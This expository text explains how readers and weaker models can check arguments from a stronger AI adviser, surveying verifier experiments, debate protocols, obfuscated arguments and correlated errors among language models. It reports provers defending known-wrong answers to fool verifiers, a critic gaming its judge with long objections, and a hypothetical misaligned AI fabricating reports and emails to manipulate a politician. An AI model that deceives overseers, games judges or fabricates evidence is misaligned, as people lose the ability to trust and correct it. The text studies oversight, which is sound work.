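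Dividing a large check into small ones can make it more reliable. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can redo the whole multiplication or use a quick random test that a wrong product fails at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared these options using assumed human error rates, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Redoing the multiplication could let through 6.2% of false claims, while five quick tests met both targets. When they assumed that people found the full multiplication easier, it also met both targets. Nobody has yet measured the human error rates needed to settle such comparisons.

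The soundness guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim, so the adviser can keep submitting new schedules until a bad one passes. The organizer also needs a complete list of what could be wrong. Nobody can write such a list for most arguments, so nobody knows what value of q to use.

### AI models as verifiers

Even without such guarantees, researchers can measure how well a weaker model questions a stronger one. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) use a method they call Prover-Verifier Deliberation. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

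The researchers used 198 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from a harder one, Humanity's Last Exam. In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues report how often verifiers accepted right and wrong initial answers that the prover hadn't changed:

| Test | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Would move a 10% credence to |
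|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 | 58% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 | 18% |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges claims it partly understands and accepts those it can't evaluate. If they are right, its approval is least reliable on the questions where the reader most needs help.

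Sedoc and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In the first, the prover makes a mistake in reasoning, which a verifier can often spot without much expertise by asking how one step follows from another. In chemistry, where many questions need long derivations, GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of the answers, but all of those were right. In the second, the prover starts from a false belief about the facts, and the verifier needs to know enough to question it. In the third, the verifier asks good questions but accepts any confident reply.

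A verifier can be poor even when most of the answers it accepts are right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the prover and a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the verifier, 97% of the accepted answers were right. But 91% of the answers it didn't accept were also right, so acceptance added little evidence that an answer was correct.

Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover defends the answer it considers best. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend answers it knew were wrong, and Haiku accepted 6% of them. When they added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defense should be convincing, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku had accepted more of Sonnet's own mistakes (15%), probably because those were mostly on questions that were hard for both models. The adviser's mistakes are likely to be of that kind. The experiment also covers only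 two sets of instructions, so a prover trained to get past Haiku might succeed much more often.

### When each judge sees only one step

A long argument may be too much for any one checker, and one option is to divide it among many people. The research organization Ought (2020) tested this with claims about movie reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert who had read the whole review wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported it with smaller claims and backed those with quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

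Ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones passed under the best rule Ought found for combining the judges' estimates. But the team chose that rule after seeing the results, and the outcome depended heavily on the choice. Under another reasonable rule, 12 true claims and nine false ones passed, so a pass would raise a reader's credence in a claim from 10% to only about 13%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

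In eight of the nine false claims that passed under that second rule, judges overlooked missing evidence. One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a movie's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims mentioned the movie's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the movie was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the movie's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The expert arguing against the claim could reply only with quotations, so they couldn't point out that evidence was missing.

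Short quotations could also leave out necessary context. One review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which made it seem plausible that they were in high school. Other parts of the review suggested they were older, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Similarly, a judge who sees only one page of the adviser's argument can't notice that a key word changes meaning later.

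### Flaws that nobody can find

Another approach is to have a second AI system look for the flaws. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. One might claim that a long computer program works, and the other that a particular function gives the wrong result. They could then narrow the dispute until it depended on, say, which version of a software library the program uses. The judge could look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

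*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in theory, the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the debate for a very broad class of hard problems. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles the number of bits.

But this works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano describe arguments where this is practically impossible, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

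Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. There are quick tests that show it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it *is* prime can pick some number X and make two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factors less than X.
2. It has no prime factors greater than X, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell whether a part of the range contains a factor could use that ability to find the factors. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller parts, and almost every part the judge checks will contain no factors.

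Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this particular trick, since proving that a number is composite is much easier than factoring it. But they managed to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

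Honest arguments can look much the same. One that Barnes and Christiano had only partly written out already contained about 30 claims, and the two sides' largest disagreement about a final claim was whether its probability was nearly 100% or only 96%. A judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to decide such cases correctly, which is probably unrealistic.

Training on approval could produce obfuscated arguments, since judges can't penalize flaws they can't find. Suppose the adviser's argument has 1,000 steps and, if the conclusion is false, exactly one of them is wrong. A doctor who checks 60 steps at random then has a 6% chance of finding the wrong step. If she finds nothing wrong, a reader who thought the conclusion was 10% likely to be true should raise that only to 10.6%.

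Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail.

### Debates that reward robust arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turn this requirement into rules for a debate. A prover, Alice, defends an answer, and an estimator, Bob, judges how likely her claims are:

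1. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob estimates the probability of each, and of each combination of them.
3. Alice picks a smaller claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns more the larger the errors she finds in Bob's estimates, and Bob loses what she earns. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, which means Alice's conclusion is false. The claim she picks will probably be true, but Bob's estimate for it was only 10 points too low, so she gains little.

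Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win with a suitable argument, and that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with an amount of computation comparable to hers. There are several conditions:

- An honest Alice has to be able to answer every smaller question that might come up.
- Her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't make a large difference to the conclusion.
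- Bob needs access to the same abilities as Alice. His work also grows exponentially with the number of claims she makes at each step, so there can't be many.
- The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

Stability was the hardest condition to define. The main theorem originally treated it incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, for example, an appeal to the majority is stable, because up to a sixth of all the studies could be worthless without changing the majority result. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is much less stable, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

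If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when her conclusion is true. The debate therefore protects people from obfuscation by rejecting some good arguments, including many that resemble mathematical proofs.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler set of rules for the same kinds of problems. At each step, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims for further debate. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know where the errors are, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a one in four chance of being one she is wrong about. If she claimed only 50 supporting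 papers, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob would object that her argument is too sensitive.

These odds multiply when the debate has several levels. With four levels of 99 claims each, there are about 96 million final claims. Bob has at least a one in 256 chance of reaching a false one in a single debate, so about 770 debates give him a 95% chance of finding one. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better if they use human judgments only as answers to questions and assume nothing more about how people judge.

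Both results assume that people judge the final claims correctly. If people tend to make the same mistake about those claims, Alice may be able to build her argument on that mistake.

### Does debate help weak judges in practice?

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't see a story answered questions about it more accurately after a debate between two people who could see it than after hearing from one adviser. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found similar benefits with language models, and the benefits grew when the debaters' arguments were optimized for persuasiveness. But Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text.

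*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model with access to all the information judged. The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when there was a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

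A critic can also learn to persuade. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on math problems to convince a weaker AI judge. The model got better at winning approval while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from about 73% to 75%. But in early trials the critic learned to sway the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it soon won almost every time. The researchers prevented this by limiting objections to 150 words, which also ruled out some useful explanations.

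Some judges may do better when the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two advisers try to settle their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative method, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

Debate seems to help human judges a little. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser, arguing for either statement, made no clear difference. When the researchers combined the votes of several people who had read the debates, giving more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Debate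 helped some AI judges but not others.

A favorable verdict from a person with 58% accuracy would raise a reader's credence in a claim from 10% to only about 13%. One from a group with 65% accuracy would raise it to about 17%. Using either verdict is better than relying on the skilled persuader's argument alone, but both fall far short of a good independent check.

### Reaching the conclusion again

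These methods all begin with something the persuader wrote, but in a blind rederivation, the weaker reasoner gets only the question. For example, we might ask the doctor which existing drugs could prevent migraines. If she arrives at the adviser's drug out of hundreds, she is unlikely to have done so by mistake.

If she knows the conclusion, she can look for reasons to support it, and many drugs have some effect that might plausibly help with migraines. If she has the whole argument, she may simply retrace it and make the same mistakes. The table shows how much this could matter, with made-up but plausible figures:

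| What the doctor gets | Reaches the conclusion if it is true | Reaches it if it is false | Reader's credence if she reaches it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| The question and the conclusion | 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |
| The full argument | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |

More help makes her more likely to reach a true conclusion, but it makes her agreement weaker evidence. Agreement in a blind attempt is also weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. If she only had to say whether this particular drug works, she could agree with the adviser by guessing.

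Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges under roughly these three conditions. On a set of logic puzzles, the strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Each answer is a grid of colored squares that has to be right in every detail, so the two models would rarely agree on a wrong answer unless they made the same mistake. But even if Pro solved every puzzle that Flash did, Flash could have reached only one in five of Pro's correct answers on its own. In another condition, judges saw a proposed answer without a defense of it. Adding the strong model's defense made judges more likely to agree with its answers, whether or not those answers were right.

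A partial hint can also steer the result. The adviser might suggest that the doctor think about how the drug affects blood vessels. That could save her weeks of work, but it could also direct her to the one line of reasoning that seems to support the drug, and away from several that don't. The risk is much smaller when she can check the result without relying on the reasoning that led to it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture revealed the whole answer, but anyone could confirm it by calculation.

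The doctor should therefore make the blind attempt and write down her answer before she sees the adviser's conclusion. Once she has seen it, she should try again and write down her answer before she reads the adviser's argument. Someone who has already read the argument can't make a blind attempt and will need to ask somebody else to do it. An AI model can start afresh in a new session, but copies of the same model will often repeat its mistakes.

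### What a failed attempt shows

If the doctor doesn't reach the adviser's conclusion, it may be false or too hard for her to reach. How much her failure should lower the reader's credence in the conclusion depends on how often she would reach a true conclusion of this kind. If she would succeed 90% of the time, the reader's credence should fall from 10% to about 1%. If she would succeed 2% of the time, the reader's credence should stay at about 10%.

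The reader could estimate a trusted reasoner's success rate by testing her on other questions whose surprising answers were later confirmed, provided she doesn't already know the answers. But questions with confirmed answers tend to be easier, so her record may overstate her ability on the question at hand. There may be no relevant record for a conclusion that no trusted reasoner could reach.

A weaker reasoner who reaches a different answer doesn't necessarily provide stronger evidence than one who gets stuck. A surprising conclusion usually contradicts what most people in the field think, and she may arrive at their view whether or not it is correct. In that case the reader learns little from her answer that they didn't already know when they set their credence at 10%.

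The doctor may also be unable to follow a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Their confidence may rest on concepts and instincts that took years to develop. An AI adviser could have such knowledge too, and if the doctor can't follow its argument, she can't tell from that alone whether it is correct or a persuasive mistake. Similarly, in the reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe, rejecting a claim means only that the human hasn't accepted it, perhaps because time ran out.

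It is different if she finds a specific error, for example that the adviser's most important study tested another drug with a similar name. The reader can look up the study and confirm this, so it doesn't matter that she is a weaker reasoner than the adviser.

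## When does agreement with separately gathered evidence count?

The doctor in the last section works by reasoning, as the adviser does. A reader can also set the argument aside and ask whether evidence that other people gathered for their own purposes supports its conclusion. If the old, cheap drug does prevent migraines, people who take it in a hospital trial should have fewer attacks, and so should patients who have taken it for years for another condition.

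Agreement between separate sources is evidence because sources that go wrong in different ways seldom arrive at the same falsehood. Suppose two witnesses who have never met report the same license plate for a car that fled an accident. Either could misremember it, but there are millions of possible wrong plates, so they are very unlikely to make the same mistake, and both are almost certainly right. A match on the car's color would be much weaker evidence, since two people can easily make the same mistake about a color. If the second witness got the plate number from the first, the match would add nothing to the first witness's report.

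### Thirteen ways to count molecules

In the early twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that atoms and molecules were real. Coko recounts in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* that historians generally credit the French physicist Jean Perrin with the argument that settled the matter. Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen.

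In one of his own experiments, he watched microscopic grains suspended in water. The grains thin out with height, as air does, at a rate that depends on Avogadro's number. He got about 6.8 × 10²³. Another method used radium, which gives off helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger found that a gram of pure radium emits about 34 billion of them per second, and other measurements showed that the same amount produces about 39 cubic millimeters of helium per year. Together these figures give the number of atoms in a given volume of gas, and from that an Avogadro's number of about 6.2 × 10²³. Other methods used the viscosity of gases and the blueness of the sky.

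All thirteen results lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. A mistake about how grains settle in water would not affect a count of helium atoms, so such different methods would be very unlikely to agree this closely if there were no molecules to count. Physicists checked single steps in the same way. Erich Regener had counted radioactive particles by the flashes they made on a screen, but some particles might not have made a flash. Rutherford and Geiger's electrical counter gave the same numbers, which removed most of that doubt.

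The modern value of Avogadro's number is 6.02 × 10²³. Perrin's thirteen estimates average about 10% more than that, and none is clearly below it, so some of the methods may have shared an error. The estimates' agreement was very good evidence that molecules exist, but weaker evidence for the exact number.

Philosophers disagree about how much the agreement contributed. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that the usual story distorts both what Perrin did and why it mattered. Coko thinks the numerical agreement was crucial in convincing other scientists, and points out that some of the methods were independent in their history as well as in their theory. Historical independence matters when checking an argument built to persuade, because a source can use a different method and still get its conclusion from the persuader.

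The nineteenth-century polymath William Whewell called this kind of support the consilience of inductions. A hypothesis has this support when it accounts for several different classes of facts. According to Coko, writers of the period thought a false hypothesis would be unlikely to do this by coincidence, and they gave most weight to facts that had played no role in forming the hypothesis.

The modern term is robustness. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several ways of deriving, measuring or detecting it that are at least partly independent. He contrasts this with relying on one long deduction. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the argument has a 33% chance of containing an error. But if three separate arguments of this length reach the same conclusion, the chance that all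 three contain an error is under 4%. He concludes, "Fallible thinkers should avoid long serial chains of reasoning." Three arguments from the adviser would not count as separate, because the same training shaped them all.

### What independence requires

Two good thermometers nearly always agree, and that doesn't make either of them redundant, because both respond to the temperature. The agreement that causes trouble is agreement in error. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, state the condition that two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, should meet if they are to support a hypothesis H independently:

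P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | ¬H) = P(E₁ | ¬H) × P(E₂ | ¬H)

In words, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of the other. When both equations hold, we can multiply the likelihood ratios, so ratios of 4 and 5 combine to give 20.

The second equation fails most often. Suppose two clinics that have never been in contact give the migraine drug to their patients, and in both clinics most patients have fewer attacks the following month. People tend to seek treatment when their migraines are at their worst, and many then improve whatever they take. Both clinics might therefore report success even if the drug did nothing. A third clinic's report would add very little, but a trial comparing the drug with a placebo would add a lot, because it could show no benefit from the drug even if most patients improved.

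Scientists have made this mistake with much more sophisticated methods. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, using electron microscopes, light microscopes and several ways of preserving the cells. Most biologists now think mesosomes were artifacts. According to Stegenga and Menon, the apparently different kinds of evidence had all relied on the same technique for preparing samples.

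A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on a shared step. In 1944, Oswald Avery and colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that DNA passes traits between certain bacteria. Critics replied that all six tests used samples purified the same way, which might have contained traces of protein. The criticism was reasonable, although Avery's team turned out to be right. It was an undercutting defeater, which weakened the support the six tests gave one another.

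Using different methods isn't always enough either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla. The detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both from the murderer. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while each figure is 40% for the others. Each clue alone would raise the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower it to 33%. The clues are dependent because of how the two features are distributed among the suspects, even though examining a hair and testing blood are unrelated procedures.

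People can also share errors because they share habits of thought. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as individuals. Biologists with different sympathies had built them, and nearly all implied that group selection rarely matters. When Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, it had large effects. He then identified five unrealistic assumptions that worked against group selection, and every model made at least three of them. Wimsatt blames a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

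### What correlated errors cost

Shared errors quickly reduce the value of a second check. Suppose each of two checks passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises a reader's credence from 10% to 50%. If the checks are independent, 81% of true claims and 1% of false ones pass both, so the combined ratio is 81 and the credence rises to 90%.

Now suppose that half the time the second check merely repeats the first, perhaps because a busy reviewer copies a colleague's verdict. The chances of passing both are:

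- for a true claim, ½ × 90% + ½ × 81% = 85.5%
- for a false claim, ½ × 10% + ½ × 1% = 5.5%

The ratio is 85.5 divided by 5.5, or about 15.5. The copying hardly changes how often true claims pass both checks, but it makes a false claim more than five times as likely to pass both.

| How often the second check repeats the first | Likelihood ratio of two passes | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
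| Never | 81 | 90% |
| 10% of the time | 43 | 83% |
| 50% of the time | 15.5 | 63% |
| Always | 9 | 50% |

Even a small chance of complete dependence matters when there are many checks. Ten independent passes would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 billion. If there is a 1% chance that the other nine merely repeat the first, the ratio is only about 350. The reader would then learn more by finding out whether the checks are independent than by adding an eleventh.

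### Are AI models independent of one another?

A person who doubts one chatbot's answer may well ask another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when their makers and designs were different.

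Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict, and found that the overlap grew with capability, even between models from different developers. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that one reason is that a judge will approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

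One way to express the loss is as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together, they carry roughly as much information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible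 readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli estimated that differences in difficulty, measured by how much those people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

The pattern holds for much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The errors of much weaker open models, which were right about 66% of the time, were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models (0.07).

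These figures allow a rough estimate of a second opinion's value as evidence. The table assumes that such judges assess a claim directly and are equally accurate on true and false claims.

| Who approves the claim | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One leading model | 11.5 | 56% |
| Two leading models, with correlated errors | 19 | 67% |
| One leading model and one weak open model | 17 | 65% |
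| Two leading models, if they were independent | 132 | 94% |

A second leading model adds only slightly more than a weak model that makes different mistakes, but this doesn't justify letting weak models outvote strong ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

Other recent work also finds that models tend to make the same errors. When models fail a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that models with different origins agreed on errors about as often as models with a common origin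 (43.9% and 42.0%). Even using a different type of system may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by a judge of another kind, though a few of those "errors" could be mistakes in the answer key.

Most of these tests used questions with short answers, and nobody had optimized the wrong answers to persuade. An argument shaped by training to satisfy human judges might exploit weaknesses that many models learned from the same human writing. If so, the models' errors about that argument would be even more correlated than their errors in these tests.

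### When every source leads back to the persuader

Sources can also agree because one of them influenced the rest. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician whose AI claims that a longtime advisor is secretly working against them. The chief of staff has noticed that the advisor is often absent. A think tank report criticizes the advisor's record, and angry emails arrive from constituents. But the AI fabricated the report and some of the emails, and amplified the other emails. All six sources that support the claim trace back to the same AI.

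This can happen without any plan to deceive. A reader who searches for the migraine drug might find a news article, a doctor's newsletter and a patient forum that all recommend it. If the journalist, the doctor and several of the patients had all asked the same adviser, the reader would have found one person's opinion repeated in three places.

Shared mistakes are a good clue to a shared source. If two articles about the drug both misspell the same researcher's name, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Shared true statements are a weaker clue, since independent writers should agree on those. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, but it is hard to believe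 that there was none.

The date of the evidence can help too. A survey published in 2015 can't have copied an argument that the adviser wrote in 2026, provided that a library or an archive confirms the survey's date. However, the adviser may have learned about the drug from that survey. The survey would still support the conclusion, but the reader should count it and the argument as one source.

Predictions fixed in advance avoid this problem. The adviser might predict that in a set of medical records nobody has analyzed yet, people taking the drug will have at least a third fewer migraines than similar people who don't. If this prediction has an 80% chance of coming true when the drug works and a 5% chance when it doesn't, its coming true would raise the reader's credence that the drug works from 10% to 64%. The adviser has to deposit *all* its predictions with someone else beforehand, because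 otherwise it could make many and mention only the successes.

It also matters what the people collecting the evidence know. Nurses who have heard that the drug is promising may record a borderline headache as a mild one. In a well-run trial, the people assessing patients don't know who is taking the drug. Ideally they also don't know what the adviser concluded, so its argument can't influence what they write down.

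All these tests check for influence between sources, so they would miss errors that sources share without having been in contact, as the two clinics did. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such errors. A reader who wants to rely on two sources can take questions whose answers are now known and check whether both sources got the same ones wrong.

### What if the persuader chose a conclusion that already fits?

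An adviser that has read most of the published evidence about a drug can choose a conclusion the evidence supports. Agreement with that evidence is then guaranteed, so it may seem to give no reason to believe the conclusion.

Evidence can support an adviser's conclusion even if the adviser saw the evidence before choosing the conclusion. Suppose that 10% of the possible conclusions about old drugs are true, and that the existing evidence fits 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, the same rates as for the single check considered earlier. If the adviser picks at random from the conclusions that fit, its choice has a 67% chance of being true, the same as if the reader had picked it. But the reader can't treat the fit as a sign that the adviser is reliable, since the adviser looked at the evidence first.

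The objection is much stronger when the persuader can adjust the conclusion until it fits. If the drug shows no benefit overall, the adviser can look for one in women over 40, in people whose migraines come with nausea, or in any other group. Searching through groups has the same effect as searching through drafts of an argument. If there are 20 groups, each with an independent 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, finding one that does raises the reader's credence only from 10% to about 15%. So when a conclusion is oddly specific, the reader has reason to ask how many others the adviser tried.

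The reader may also have counted the evidence already. If they knew about the 2015 survey when they set their credence at 10%, they have no reason to raise it when they learn that the adviser's conclusion agrees with the survey.

New evidence avoids all three difficulties, because the adviser can't fit its conclusion to results that don't exist yet. This is a good reason to follow Whewell's contemporaries in giving most weight to facts that played no role in forming a hypothesis. But a persuader can still choose safe predictions. "Many patients will report fewer headaches within a month" would probably come true even if the drug were useless, for the same reason that patients at the two clinics improved. A successful prediction counts for much only if it would probably have failed had the conclusion been false.

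## Why are such checks scarce for moral conclusions?

Suppose the adviser now argues that it is wrong to keep pets, however kindly their owners treat them. The reader again starts at 10%. The checks described so far can help with the factual parts of the long argument. If the adviser claims that dogs left alone for eight hours show signs of stress, the reader can ask a veterinarian, look for studies or wait for new data. But the reader could confirm every factual claim and still not know whether keeping pets is wrong. That also depends on whether a comfortable life makes up for a lack of freedom, which no trial measures.

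Philosophers who write about moral expertise have supplied most of an argument for why moral conclusions seldom get an independent check:

1. A reader with a reason to distrust a persuader needs a check that doesn't depend on the persuader.
2. In many subjects, the facts provide one. Anyone can tell a good weather forecaster from a bad one by watching the weather, even if they can't forecast it themselves.
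3. Nobody can observe moral facts in this way. To find out whether a moral adviser is right, a person has to reason about morality.
4. People consult a moral adviser about questions that their own moral reasoning can't settle.
5. So they can't check the adviser on the questions where they need it, and a debunked moral argument has little to restore it.

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, uses the third step to help explain a puzzle for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If some of these facts are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them, and it should be reasonable to take their word. Yet taking someone's word on a moral question often seems odd. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Luc believes that Tartu is in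 Estonia because Sarah, who knows geography, told him so. That seems fine, but it seems suspicious that John believes eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie told him so. Part of McGrath's explanation is that people have no independent access to the moral facts, so John can't find out how often Stephanie is right.

McGrath accepts that moral advice is often unproblematic. John may ask Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar, or ask her to suggest a grade for a student who has annoyed him all semester. In the first case she supplies a fact, and in the second she corrects for his bias. Other people can check both, by counting the lives saved or by grading the paper without knowing who wrote it. The puzzle concerns moral advice between two people who know the same facts and are equally clear-headed.

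The fourth step concerns the person asking for advice. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) points out that anyone who defers to an expert implicitly admits that they can't adequately evaluate the evidence themselves. This does no harm with a weather forecaster, because the person can still see whether it rains. But a layperson who can't tell whether moral advice is correct has no comparable way to check it, and one who can tell doesn't need the adviser. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem.

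### Testing an adviser against one's own judgment

Three weeks of forecasts can be enough to tell a good weather forecaster from a worse one. Suppose one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. The first is about 90 times as likely as the second to get exactly 18 of 20 days right, so if an unknown forecaster has that record, it is strong evidence that they are the better one.

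Now suppose the reader tests moral advisers on hard yes-or-no questions and can only compare their answers with their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time on such questions. If the reader and the adviser make their mistakes independently, the scores come out as follows:

| How the reader scores the answers | Adviser who is right 90% of the time | Adviser who is right 60% of the time | Adviser who gives whatever answer the reader favors |
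|---|---|---|---|
| Against the facts | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Against the reader's own judgment | 58% | 52% | 100% |

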